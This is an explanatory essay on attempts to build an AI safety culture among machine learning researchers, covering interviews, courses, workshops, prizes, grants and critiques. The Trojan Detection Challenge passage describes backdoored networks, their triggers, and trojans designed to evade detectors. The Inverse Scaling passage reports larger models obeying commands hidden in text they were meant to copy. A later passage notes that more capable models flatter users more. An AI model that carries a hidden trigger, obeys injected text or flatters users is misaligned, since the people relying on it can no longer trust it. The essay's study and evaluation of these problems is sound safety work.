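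Because 95% of people replied, the missing answers hardly matter. If the interview had affected none of the four people who did not reply, the figures would fall only to 49% and 14%. But the questions were too simple to show what had changed. A new action could be anything from reading an article to starting a research project, and a lasting effect could make someone either more or less worried about AI.

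The other answers make it doubtful that the interviews had persuaded most of the 51% who reported a lasting effect. Of the people who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of the rest. Some sceptics may have accepted the argument later, while others may just have found the discussion interesting.

None of the 11 researchers who had seemed potentially interested in alignment research reported a new action, while a quarter of the 28 who had said no to it did. With so few people, a gap this large in that direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The result is still a reason not to treat interest expressed in a conversation as a sign that someone's work will change.

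There was also no control group, and much had happened in AI between the interviews and the email. In April and May 2022, companies announced the image generator DALL-E 2 and Gato, a single network that could play games, caption pictures and control a robot arm. Researchers whose beliefs changed that spring may have overestimated the interview's influence. They were also answering the person who had paid and argued with them, which may have encouraged polite answers.

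In a better experiment, interviewers would randomly assign researchers to discuss either AI risk or another subject, ask both groups the same questions about AI risk before and after, and then examine the papers the researchers later wrote. Nobody did this with Gates's interviewees, so the 15% may include actions that people would have taken anyway.

The analysis of the interviews also had weaknesses. One person assigned most of the labels for the researchers' opinions, knowing what else each researcher had said, and nobody checked all the labels. Gates also did not ask everyone every question. The list of common objections is therefore more reliable than the exact share of researchers who held each one. Readers can check some of this, because 83 researchers let the project share anonymous transcripts. The *AI Risk Discussions* website also has a guide by Lukas Trötzmüller to the common objections,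 with replies.

Taken at face value, one reported action for about every seven interviews would be a good result for such an inexpensive method, but the interviews would reach few researchers. If 5% of 20,000 researchers agreed to talk, interviewers could hold 1,000 conversations and might expect about 140 reported actions. That could help a small field find recruits, but the culture would change only if those people influenced the other 95%.

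### Could anyone predict who would be interested?

Gates later spent more than 40 hours looking for traits that predicted a researcher's views or response to the interview. People who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a rank correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also had a higher average h-index, a measure based on how many well-cited papers someone has written. If this pattern is real, it is good news for the effort to change the culture, since prominent researchers have more influence over what others value.

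The correlation with university rank may be due to chance, however. The analysis compared more than 350 pairs of traits and answers, so chance alone should have produced about 18 correlations that were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Two versions of the analysis, which classified research fields differently, found 17 and 26. The correlation with university rank was among the strongest, but with so many comparisons, one that strong was not unlikely to appear by chance.

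Nobody who thought general AI was impossible expressed interest in alignment research, and Gates concluded that expecting such systems was almost a precondition for concern. This is plausible, though Gates had seldom asked those people whether they were interested. Almost the only predictor of who would report a lasting effect was whether the person had said at the end of the interview that they had changed their mind (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Each person gave both answers to the same interviewer, so a tendency to be agreeable might explain part of the correlation.

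### What researchers liked to read

Conversations take time, so Gates and Collin Burns also ran a pilot study of eight written and recorded introductions to AI safety. They showed these to randomly selected authors from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2021. Between 28 and 30 people rated each one from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it.

*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, ranked first, followed by Gates's own talk and an essay by Sam Bowman, a specialist in language processing. Essays and talks popular among effective altruists ranked lower, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power ranked last. In their comments, participants asked for evidence and for the views of AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

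Readers of *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* noticed that the study had measured approval rather than persuasion. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so a reader could agree with all of them without changing what they did. One commenter thought that an article on another subject could have won. Another suspected that the participants were responding to the writers' standing in the field, and proposed showing people the same texts with the names swapped. The participants probably also knew that Gates had written one of the items, though Gates doubted that this had affected the results much.

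Commenters disagreed about what to do with the findings. One suggested starting with uncontroversial material, because researchers who began to think about the subject might reach the more worrying conclusions themselves. Another was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments because they were convincing rather than true, since people can promote false claims the same way. A larger study could settle part of this disagreement by asking readers how much each text had changed their minds, as one commenter suggested, and by checking months later whether they had acted on it.

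## What did the courses, workshops and prizes of 2022 do, and what did they achieve?

The programmes of 2022 offered much of what Gates's interviewees had said they would need before working on alignment. Courses taught the necessary skills, workshops and competitions brought safety to the main conferences, and prizes and grants paid researchers to work on it. Hendrycks was involved in many of them. By then he ran the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that combined safety research with field-building.

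### Teaching the skills

Hendrycks produced a free online course on machine learning safety, Introduction to ML Safety. It began with theories from safety engineering of how accidents happen, then covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. In a typical lesson, students learned how tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, and how training on such pictures makes it harder to fool. Existential risk came near the end, so students could learn most of the material without taking a view on that risk.

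In the summer of 2022, CAIS paid students to take this course after introductory machine learning material from several universities. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program* described a nine-week programme to prepare undergraduates for safety research. Students who finished everything received $4,500. The money came from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

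More than 450 people applied, according to Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme. CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The application form asked whether students were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, and many assumed this was an exaggeration. Staff also suspected 19 students of plagiarism. Woodside had not expected this from people involved in effective altruism, and thought the stipends had probably made it worse. But most graduates said they could not have taken part without the money.

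Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. Every graduate answered because CAIS held back the last of the stipend until they did. The dropouts did not answer, and if none of them had come to think safety was more important, the share would fall from 70% of graduates to 42% of all participants.

Most of these students were interested in the subject before they arrived. Woodside reported that 90% of graduates already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, and 66% had read a book on AI safety. CAIS had advertised mainly on websites and in groups where such people gather. The programme may have made interested students more capable, which is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether a course can interest a typical machine learning student.

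AGI Safety Fundamentals, a part-time course that began in Cambridge, England, cost much less per person because it paid no stipends. Participants read about alignment each week and discussed it in small groups with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact, which now runs the course, put the cost at about £440 per student in its *2022 AI alignment course impact*. The organisers received 450 applications for the 2022 course and offered 342 places.

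BlueDot Impact later looked up all 342 people online and sent them a survey in January 2024. It estimated that 18 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted and that 123 were doing so roughly full-time two years later. Of the additional 105, 85 had already wanted to work on safety when they applied. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot Impact believed that most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

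The whole course cost about £150,000, or £1,400 for each of the 105 people and £7,500 for each of the 20. Either would be a low price for a researcher's career. The 20 are the fairer measure of how many people the course redirected, but even that number depends on the organisers' judgement of what people would otherwise have done. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew many people towards AI safety who had never taken a course. The organisers also did not know who had attended the sessions or done the reading, so some of the 123 may have had little to do with the course.

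MATS, a fellowship then called SERI MATS, offered a third kind of training, in which experienced safety researchers supervised newcomers' projects. Its first full-scale programme, in the summer of 2022, had 31 scholars and seven mentors from organisations such as OpenAI and MIRI, according to *Megan Kinniment*, MATS's profile of a former scholar. The scholars worked online for five weeks and then in Berkeley for eight. A fellowship like this can turn someone who already cares about safety into a working researcher, but it was not designed to change the opinions of people who don't want to apply.

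### Making safety respectable at NeurIPS

Established researchers were unlikely to take a summer course, so CAIS ran a workshop at NeurIPS, a conference they already attended. The main conferences let outside groups run workshops on particular subjects, where researchers present papers and meet others with similar interests. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* says the organisers believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. A year earlier, Hendrycks had only hinted at the subject in his research agenda because he thought it was too off-putting.

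The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes. Half was for the best papers on any safety topic, so a researcher who cared only about making image classifiers reliable could win. The other half was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about the risk or ways to reduce it.

Hendrycks and Mazeika had supplied a format for such explanations, the X-Risk Sheet, which authors could attach to a safety paper. They based their approach on a formula from risk analysis:

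Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the risk of a leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building away from towns (exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces people's exposure to it, and robustness makes systems less vulnerable. An author working on detecting unusual inputs could therefore explain that the method helps operators notice a dangerous system before it does harm.

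Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to consider whether a safety project would also make AI more capable, because a method that increased both safety and capabilities might leave the world no safer. They did not ask every author to name a disaster the work would prevent, since research could also help indirectly.

This proposal avoided some of the problems with the impact statements that NeurIPS required in 2020. It was voluntary, it gave authors a framework, and the workshop paid for good answers, much as Prunkl and colleagues had suggested. But it was meant for people already writing safety papers. Authors could also compete for the money by adding an analysis to a finished paper, even if the analysis had not influenced their choice of project.

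The ML Safety website, which served the same community, similarly listed "power aversion" (getting AI systems not to seek power) alongside conventional topics such as adversaries and anomalies. This made an unfamiliar concern look like one more technical problem, and a researcher could cite the list without having to defend a prediction about human extinction.

### Competitions

The Trojan Detection Challenge, an official NeurIPS 2022 competition, scored researchers' methods for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a neural network. A network with a trojan works normally until it meets a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and then gives the answer the attacker chose. The organisers wanted better ways to find such networks before anyone used them. Similar methods might eventually expose an AI system that behaves well only until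 it has a chance to misbehave.

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reported that 193 teams joined the contest and 70 of them made a total of 1,210 submissions. Open Philanthropy provided the $50,000 prize fund. In the main track, contestants received networks labelled as clean or trojaned, used them to build a detector, and ran it on unlabelled networks. The score was the chance that the detector would rate a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

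The best existing detector scored 73.7%, and the winning team scored 99.98%. In another track, contestants designed trojans to be hard to find. For a final round, the organisers used one of the best designs to make 1,000 new networks, half of them trojaned. Existing detectors scored between 49% and 60%, but two teams scored 100%. One winning approach simply calculated summary statistics for the numbers inside each layer of a network.

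These results are impressive for a small prize, and they support Hendrycks's view that a clearly defined problem with a measurable score attracts capable people. They are weaker evidence about dangerous AI, because the networks were small image classifiers and the organisers had planted the trojans themselves. Contestants also had hundreds of labelled examples to learn from, which nobody would have for a new system with a hidden aim of its own.

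The track for designing trojans also had a flaw that alignment researchers would recognise, because contestants optimised the score at the expense of its purpose. Mazeika and colleagues had rewarded contestants for making certain detectors score as low as possible, and contestants pushed some scores below 50%. A detector that is reliably wrong is useful, because one can reverse its verdicts. The best designs still beat the earlier ones after the organisers allowed for this.

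In the Inverse Scaling Prize, researchers looked for tasks on which language models did worse as they became larger. Larger models usually do better, so exceptions might reveal something harmful in how companies train them. The Future Fund promised $250,000 in prize money. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) described 99 submissions over two rounds, some of them revisions of earlier entries.

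In one winning task, the model had to finish "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and complete the familiar saying. In another, larger models were more likely to follow a command hidden in text they were only supposed to copy. The contestants warned that this would be a major security threat wherever a model handled text from untrusted sources.

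The organisers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 and no first or second prizes, so they spent only 22% of the money on offer. They explained in *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners* that they had not found the "robust, major long-term-relevant problems" that would have deserved the grand prize. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks improved again in still larger models. That made the tasks less alarming, but McKenzie and colleagues concluded that if a trend can reverse, developers cannot rely on small models to predict how a larger one will fail.

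The winners also became co-authors of the paper on the prize, at no cost to the funders. Researchers are rewarded for publishing, so co-authorship may have mattered to them as much as $5,000.

Other competitions offered more money. In the autumn of 2022, the ML Safety Newsletter advertised $625,000 for AI systems that could forecast world events and $100,000 for systems that could recognise morally ambiguous situations. Together with the workshop and the two contests above, this came to more than $1.1 million. The Future Fund separately offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed or changed its assumptions about the future of AI. Organisers could pay out far less than they offered, as the Inverse Scaling Prize shows.

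### Research grants

Doctoral students need several years of funding, which a prize for a few months of work does not provide. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's academic research, addressed this need in 2023 with a programme of grants for research on safe AI. Open Philanthropy and its close partner, the foundation Good Ventures, shared the cost.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals by May 2023 and January 2024. NSF wanted systems that could withstand extreme events, and ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour, both of which were also priorities in Hendrycks's agenda. The NSF synopsis said applicants had to do more than improve "accuracy, efficiency, and scalability", which are close to the merits that Birhane and colleagues had found in highly cited papers.

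NSF's first awards totalled $10.9 million, several times the combined budgets of the courses and conference programmes described above. NSF said the programme sent "a clear message to the AI research community" that it considered safety paramount. GovCIO Media's *NSF funded 500 new AI programs in 2023 with more to come* described the aim as giving software the kind of safety culture civil engineering already had. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same comparison when they wrote about bridges.

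The grants probably did more to make safety respectable than a prize from a little-known charity could, because universities value NSF funding and professors can hire students with it. But GovCIO Media reported that NSF spent over $800 million on AI in the 2023 financial year, and the first safety awards were equivalent to about 1.4% of that. A researcher deciding what to work on would have noticed both the new programme and how much more money there was for other AI research.

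### How many years of research did the programmes produce?

In 2023 CAIS tried to compare programmes like these by estimating how much useful research each would cause. It measured research in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability on a problem as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the defence of AI systems against deliberate attack. Work on a problem that CAIS considered ten times as relevant counts ten times as much. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs expected with it minus the number expected without it.

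| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| ML Safety Workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a very able scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |

In its estimate for the Trojan Detection Challenge, for example, CAIS expected about 200 contestants. It counted a professor as ten scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. Many contestants were engineers, so the 200 came to about 75 scientists.

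CAIS then estimated how the challenge would change their later research. It gave trojan research a relevance of 10 and assumed that the scientists, professors and doctoral students already spent half their time on it. It gave the other half a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It expected the challenge to shift their work slightly towards trojans, raising the average to 5.15. It expected no change in the engineers' research, and its totals imply an average gain of about 0.08 across the whole group.

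Finally, CAIS treated research as 20% less valuable for each year of delay, because people who enter a field early can influence its growth. At that rate, a 60-year period is worth only about 4.5 years of research done now. The calculation is then roughly

75 scientists × 0.08 extra relevance × 4.5 years ≈ 27 QARYs,

close to the 26 in the table. Dividing 26 by the cost of $65,000 gives about 400 QARYs per $1 million, or 390 before rounding.

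These estimates of value depend on the small gain in relevance, which nobody observed. CAIS asked people who worked on the programmes what they thought participants would do, adjusted the answers to make them consistent, and acknowledged that this method was not robust. If the gain had been half as large, the challenge would have been only slightly better value than paying a scientist directly. If it had been a tenth as large, the challenge would have been worth less than a quarter as much per dollar as paying the scientist.

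The relevance of each topic is just as uncertain. CAIS also modelled a hypothetical $50,000 contest on stopping AI systems from seeking power. It estimated a gain of 490 QARYs, 19 times the figure for the trojan contest, chiefly because it rated the topic's relevance at 100 instead of 10. CAIS calculated that reasonable disagreement about relevance could change a result more than a thousandfold. Its adjustments for delay, changes in productivity and people leaving AI research together cut the estimate for the trojan contest to about a fourteenth, with the discount for delay having the largest effect. But these adjustments affect the three conference programmes almost equally, so they do not change how the three rank.

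The figure for the social event is the hardest to believe. CAIS expected roughly 300 guests, counting anyone who stayed for more than five minutes, so 150 QARYs would mean that the event created half a year of extra research per guest. The figure is high because CAIS multiplied a tiny assumed change by a large number of people, many of them professors, and divided by a very low cost.

CAIS was evaluating several of its own programmes, which gave it a reason to be generous. Yet it rated ML Safety Scholars at about a ninth of the value of paying a scientist directly, because the programme was expensive and its students would not do much research for years. CAIS acknowledged the model's weaknesses and published the code, so critics can try their own numbers. The estimates are best read as a record of what the organisers believed, and they do not show that any programme caused a particular amount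 of research.

### What nobody measured

The CAIS models count hours of research, so a change in safety culture would barely show up in them. If a professor left the workshop with the same research plans but began to review safety papers more sympathetically, that would be a success for a programme meant to change norms, but it would add nothing to the model's estimate.

The largest gap in the evaluations is the views of researchers who took no part. Hendrycks argued that a new norm would spread from the people who adopted it to their colleagues and students, but none of the evaluations covered those colleagues. By CAIS's estimates, the challenge, the workshop and the social event reached about 1,100 people, equivalent to 7% of registrations at NeurIPS 2022. The true number was smaller, because some people took part in more than one. To change the field, the participants would have had to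 influence many researchers who took no part.

The evaluations also lacked comparison groups, which the courses could easily have had. ML Safety Scholars rejected about 350 applicants and AGI Safety Fundamentals about 100. Organisers could have compared the applicants they narrowly accepted with those they narrowly rejected, who were probably similar in ability and motivation. If many of those rejected also went into safety research, the courses would deserve less credit. For the workshop, someone could compare how authors' papers changed after they attended with how the papers of similar authors who did not attend changed over the same period.

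Gates set up the AI Safety Field Building Hub in July 2022 to reach more AI researchers. The hub aimed to make researchers as a whole more favourable to safety, as well as to recruit individuals. In *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, Gates admitted to not having done an impact assessment, and described the wider change in perception as harder to measure than the number of recruits. The hub's main new project was the pilot study of introductions to AI safety, and Gates judged its results too weak to justify expanding it without changes.

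### After FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and the Future Fund closed. ML Safety Scholars had already finished, and the Inverse Scaling Prize had stopped taking entries two weeks earlier. The Field Building Hub, which relied mainly on the Future Fund, closed after about six months. Gates had planned to expand the Hub's work but now hoped to raise money for a smaller successor called Arkose. People who had received FTX money had to worry about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators demand that recipients return past payments.

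Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, filled part of the gap. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes the funder's 2023 essay competition as a successor in spirit to the Future Fund's. The competition awarded a total of $225,000 to six entries, less than a sixth of the largest single prize the Future Fund had offered. Open Philanthropy was also paying for the trojan contest and part of the NSF programme. The effort to change researchers' culture had always had few funders, and after FTX collapsed it depended heavily on Open Philanthropy.

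The programmes for working researchers did not last as well as those that trained newcomers. The Trojan Detection Challenge returned for NeurIPS 2023 with an added track for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave. *TDC 2023 Update* (Mazeika, 2023) announced a three-hour workshop for the challenge's results. NSF's programme had only the two deadlines in its call for proposals, and NSF now lists it as archived. Professors who won grants could still hire students with them, but others could no longer apply.

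CAIS ended ML Safety Scholars after one summer and kept Introduction to ML Safety, which it expected to be better value. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) reports 60 scholars and 15 mentors, about twice as many as the year before. Only 10% of the scholars were doctoral students and 13% had a doctorate, so the programme was mostly bringing in new people rather than converting established researchers.

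BlueDot Impact also expanded, and began to pay experienced facilitators, track attendance and break up poorly attended groups. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project, up from 36% earlier that year. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, a third-party summary, reports that more than 6,000 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses, though that figure includes courses on AI policy and biological risks.

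The purpose of the courses changed as well. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* describes a course on AGI strategy as the main source of recruits for an incubator, which helps people found new organisations. This may be a better use of talented people than trying to win over researchers who publish at NeurIPS. But it relies on newcomers building their own institutions, whereas Hendrycks had wanted safety to become part of the ordinary work of thousands of existing researchers.

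## Whose idea of safety was being spread, and could the effort backfire?

Much of the money for the 2022 programmes came from a few donors connected with effective altruism. Some critics objected that the organisers were spreading one community's idea of safety, which left out discrimination, working conditions and corporate power. Others, including some in that community, worried that outreach would attract more researchers to building powerful AI, or that researchers would relabel their existing work as safety.

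### A close-knit community

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. It concluded that these activities sustain an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its example is an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads a book on the dangers of AI, chooses a career after discussions on a forum, and takes a job building language models, but still turns to the same forum for research on making the models safe. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas have influence well beyond the forums.

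FTX's money prompted the study. Shazeda Ahmed told the podcast host Justin Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that some computer science professors had used FTX grants to buy time off from teaching. They saw the money as an ordinary grant and did not ask what the donor wanted to promote. Ahmed had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism, whereas people expect researchers to disclose tobacco funding.

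Hendrycks's 2021 agenda gives this complaint some support because it only hints at existential risk, though his NeurIPS workshop was more open. A reader can also judge a robustness problem without knowing why someone proposed it. But a doctoral student about to spend years on a problem might reasonably want to know what its sponsors hope to achieve.

Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe would also fit other research fields. Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study harms such as bias and unaccountable decisions, have their own conferences and vocabulary too. Such a description can't show whether a community's beliefs are wrong or how many outsiders have adopted them. It is more useful as a warning about how errors might survive. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites the study's points that members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that people who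 share assumptions may overlook the same mistakes. It proposes that safety researchers always publish their materials so that outsiders can check them.

Defenders of the community's habits mostly argue that formal publication is too slow. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, as saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in advanced AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning is also unreliable, and some overworked reviewers have a chatbot do it for them. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, accepted these points but still thought the community's ideas got too little scrutiny.

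Researchers can reasonably post a result on a forum first because it is faster, but that doesn't justify never showing it to anyone else. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers gave for not publishing at machine learning conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. Hendrycks's conference programmes put safety papers in front of outsiders. He has also criticised trends within AI safety. According to Transformer, he called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what each part of a neural network does, "misguided", and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. The criticism of insularity therefore applies more to the forums than to the effort to reach NeurIPS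 authors, although that effort depended on the same small circle of donors.

### Future catastrophes and present harms

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher criticism. They trace AI safety to a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority), and they connect these movements to the eugenics tradition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on their argument and objects that AI companies write their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation.

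An idea with disreputable origins can still be true, so this history doesn't show that the risk is small. Torres also told Hendrix that many people at AI companies reject these ideologies or don't know about them. The objection about who decides is stronger, and persuading NeurIPS authors would not answer it, because they are hardly more representative of the public than the users of a forum.

Researchers in AI ethics more often object that existential risk takes attention away from other problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument. On this view, money, talent and attention that go to improbable future disasters are not available for harms already happening, mostly to marginalised people. In a 2023 editorial, quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of *Nature* urged people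 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". Ahmed applied the argument to lawmakers, who have little time and could spend it on problems with solutions they can already test.

The best direct test did not find that warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in all. Participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. They worried much more about immediate harms than about existential risk, and reading headlines about catastrophe did not reduce their worry about immediate harms. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

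These experiments measured concern, and a person can worry about two things at once. They therefore don't show whether the two compete for grants and university posts, which are limited. The participants were also members of the public, so the results are weak evidence of what researchers choose to work on.

Paper counts give a rough idea of how safety and ethics have fared among researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. The near-equal totals are weak evidence that safety has not driven out ethics, because two of the conferences specialise in ethics and supplied 1,473 of the papers collected. If all of those counted as ethics papers, safety papers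 outnumbered ethics papers by nearly two to one at the other ten conferences. Even that would not prove that safety displaced ethics, since ethics may have had a smaller share there all along.

Safety and ethics together made up only about 6% of the papers, so both groups have far more to gain from the other 94% than from each other. This is the best reply to the distraction argument, although it doesn't hold where a funder has set aside a fixed sum for "responsible AI" and the two groups compete for it.

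Roytburg and Miller emphasise how separate the safety and ethics groups are. In their network of authors, 83% of collaborations were between people in the same group. But just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both subjects, so many researchers do not clearly belong to either group. Roytburg and Miller also warn that very few people connect the groups, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. The figure was still 53% when they assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of that concentration is a feature of the network as a whole and has little to do with the division between the groups.

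### A broader meaning of safety

Some recent writers want to end the quarrel by widening the definition of safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they addressed into eight types. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, not human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that tying safety to existential risk excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and may turn people who doubt the existential risk against safety measures in general.

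Their method favoured a broad result. They searched for machine learning papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and they left out the forums where much of the discussion of existential risk happens. The review shows that plenty of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but it can't show what share of the field such research makes up.

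Harding and Kirk-Giannini make a practical case for the broad definition. They argue that a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and which experts governments consult, so they recommend the definition that would do most to reduce harm. They think that under such a definition, every project would be judged on its merits, whether it concerns biased hiring software or a machine that escapes control. Even this definition leaves out some of what the critics care about, including a concern that could arise when a system makes no errors. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, told Hendrix that the essential question was when it is acceptable for machines to replace people's own decisions.

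A broad definition of safety also creates a problem for people worried about catastrophe. If almost any improvement counts as safety, a company asked about loss of control can point to its work on making chatbots more polite. The NeurIPS workshop avoided part of this problem by reserving half its prize money for analysis of existential risk.

People can also cooperate without agreeing on a definition of safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with those of 1,780 safety papers. Researchers in both fields worked on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with these shared problems and leaving differences in worldview for later, much as Hendrycks had proposed for recruiting sceptics.

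### Could outreach speed up AI?

Warning researchers that AI could be catastrophic may make some of them want to build it, because the warning usually involves convincing them that AI will be extremely powerful. Torres told Hendrix that two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, had a long history in the movements that Torres and Gebru criticise. Torres added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind find funding, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had credited Yudkowsky with getting him and many others interested in AGI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise reports that "doomer" writing inspired Altman to found OpenAI, which would mean that some of the people most afraid of AI helped start the race to build it.

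These are serious examples, but they come from a time when few people took AGI seriously and one persuasive writer could make a large difference. By the end of 2022, every researcher in the field could see how powerful AI was from products such as ChatGPT, so a workshop at NeurIPS could add little to that awareness.

Courses risk training people who then take jobs making AI more capable. Evaluators could measure this by counting the graduates who go into capabilities research, then estimating how many would have done so anyway. BlueDot Impact's figure of 123 former participants in safety work does not include those who went into capabilities research.

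### When safety research makes AI more capable

Economists use "externality" for an effect on people outside a transaction, such as smoke from a factory. A capabilities externality is an increase in AI systems' abilities caused by research meant to make them safer.

Training on human preferences is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. This discourages insults and dangerous advice. But people also prefer correct and complete answers, so the same training makes the model better at programming, summarising and many other tasks. OpenAI used a version of this method to make ChatGPT. By contrast, a method that only stops a model from obeying malicious instructions does not make it better at mathematics.

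A safety method that also makes AI more capable may still be worth pursuing. A company has little commercial reason to adopt a safety method that does nothing for its product, but one that improves the product will spread even if safety culture stays the same. It may also bring dangerous systems closer. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety the method adds and whether someone else would soon have made the same improvement.

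### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Researchers argued for years, with little data, about which kinds of safety work were really capabilities work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reported the first large test. The idea came from Hendrycks, and several members of the team worked at CAIS.

The team first gave each of 26 chat models a capabilities score, using its results on twelve standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the tests on a common scale, then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted combination of test results on which the models differ most:

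Capabilities score = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*₁₂

Each *b* is the model's result on one test, and each *w* is that test's weight. This single score accounted for 71% of the variation in the models' results.

They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capabilities also ranked high on safety benchmarks. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to score as less safe. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities that strongly adds little new information. The team called correlations below 0.4 low.

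| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people use to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
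| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capabilities. A developer could raise its scores on those by training a larger model, then announce progress on safety. The researchers called this safetywashing. On other measures, more capable models did worse. They were more inclined to flatter the user, for example, even though they knew more about ethics.

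Most of the bias benchmarks, which belong to AI ethics, were fairly independent of capabilities, but the benchmarks for alignment with human preferences were not. This bears on the dispute about definitions, because by this test work on bias has a better claim to be distinct safety research than some of the work promoted by people worried about existential risk. The criticism also applies to ETHICS, one of Hendrycks's own benchmarks.

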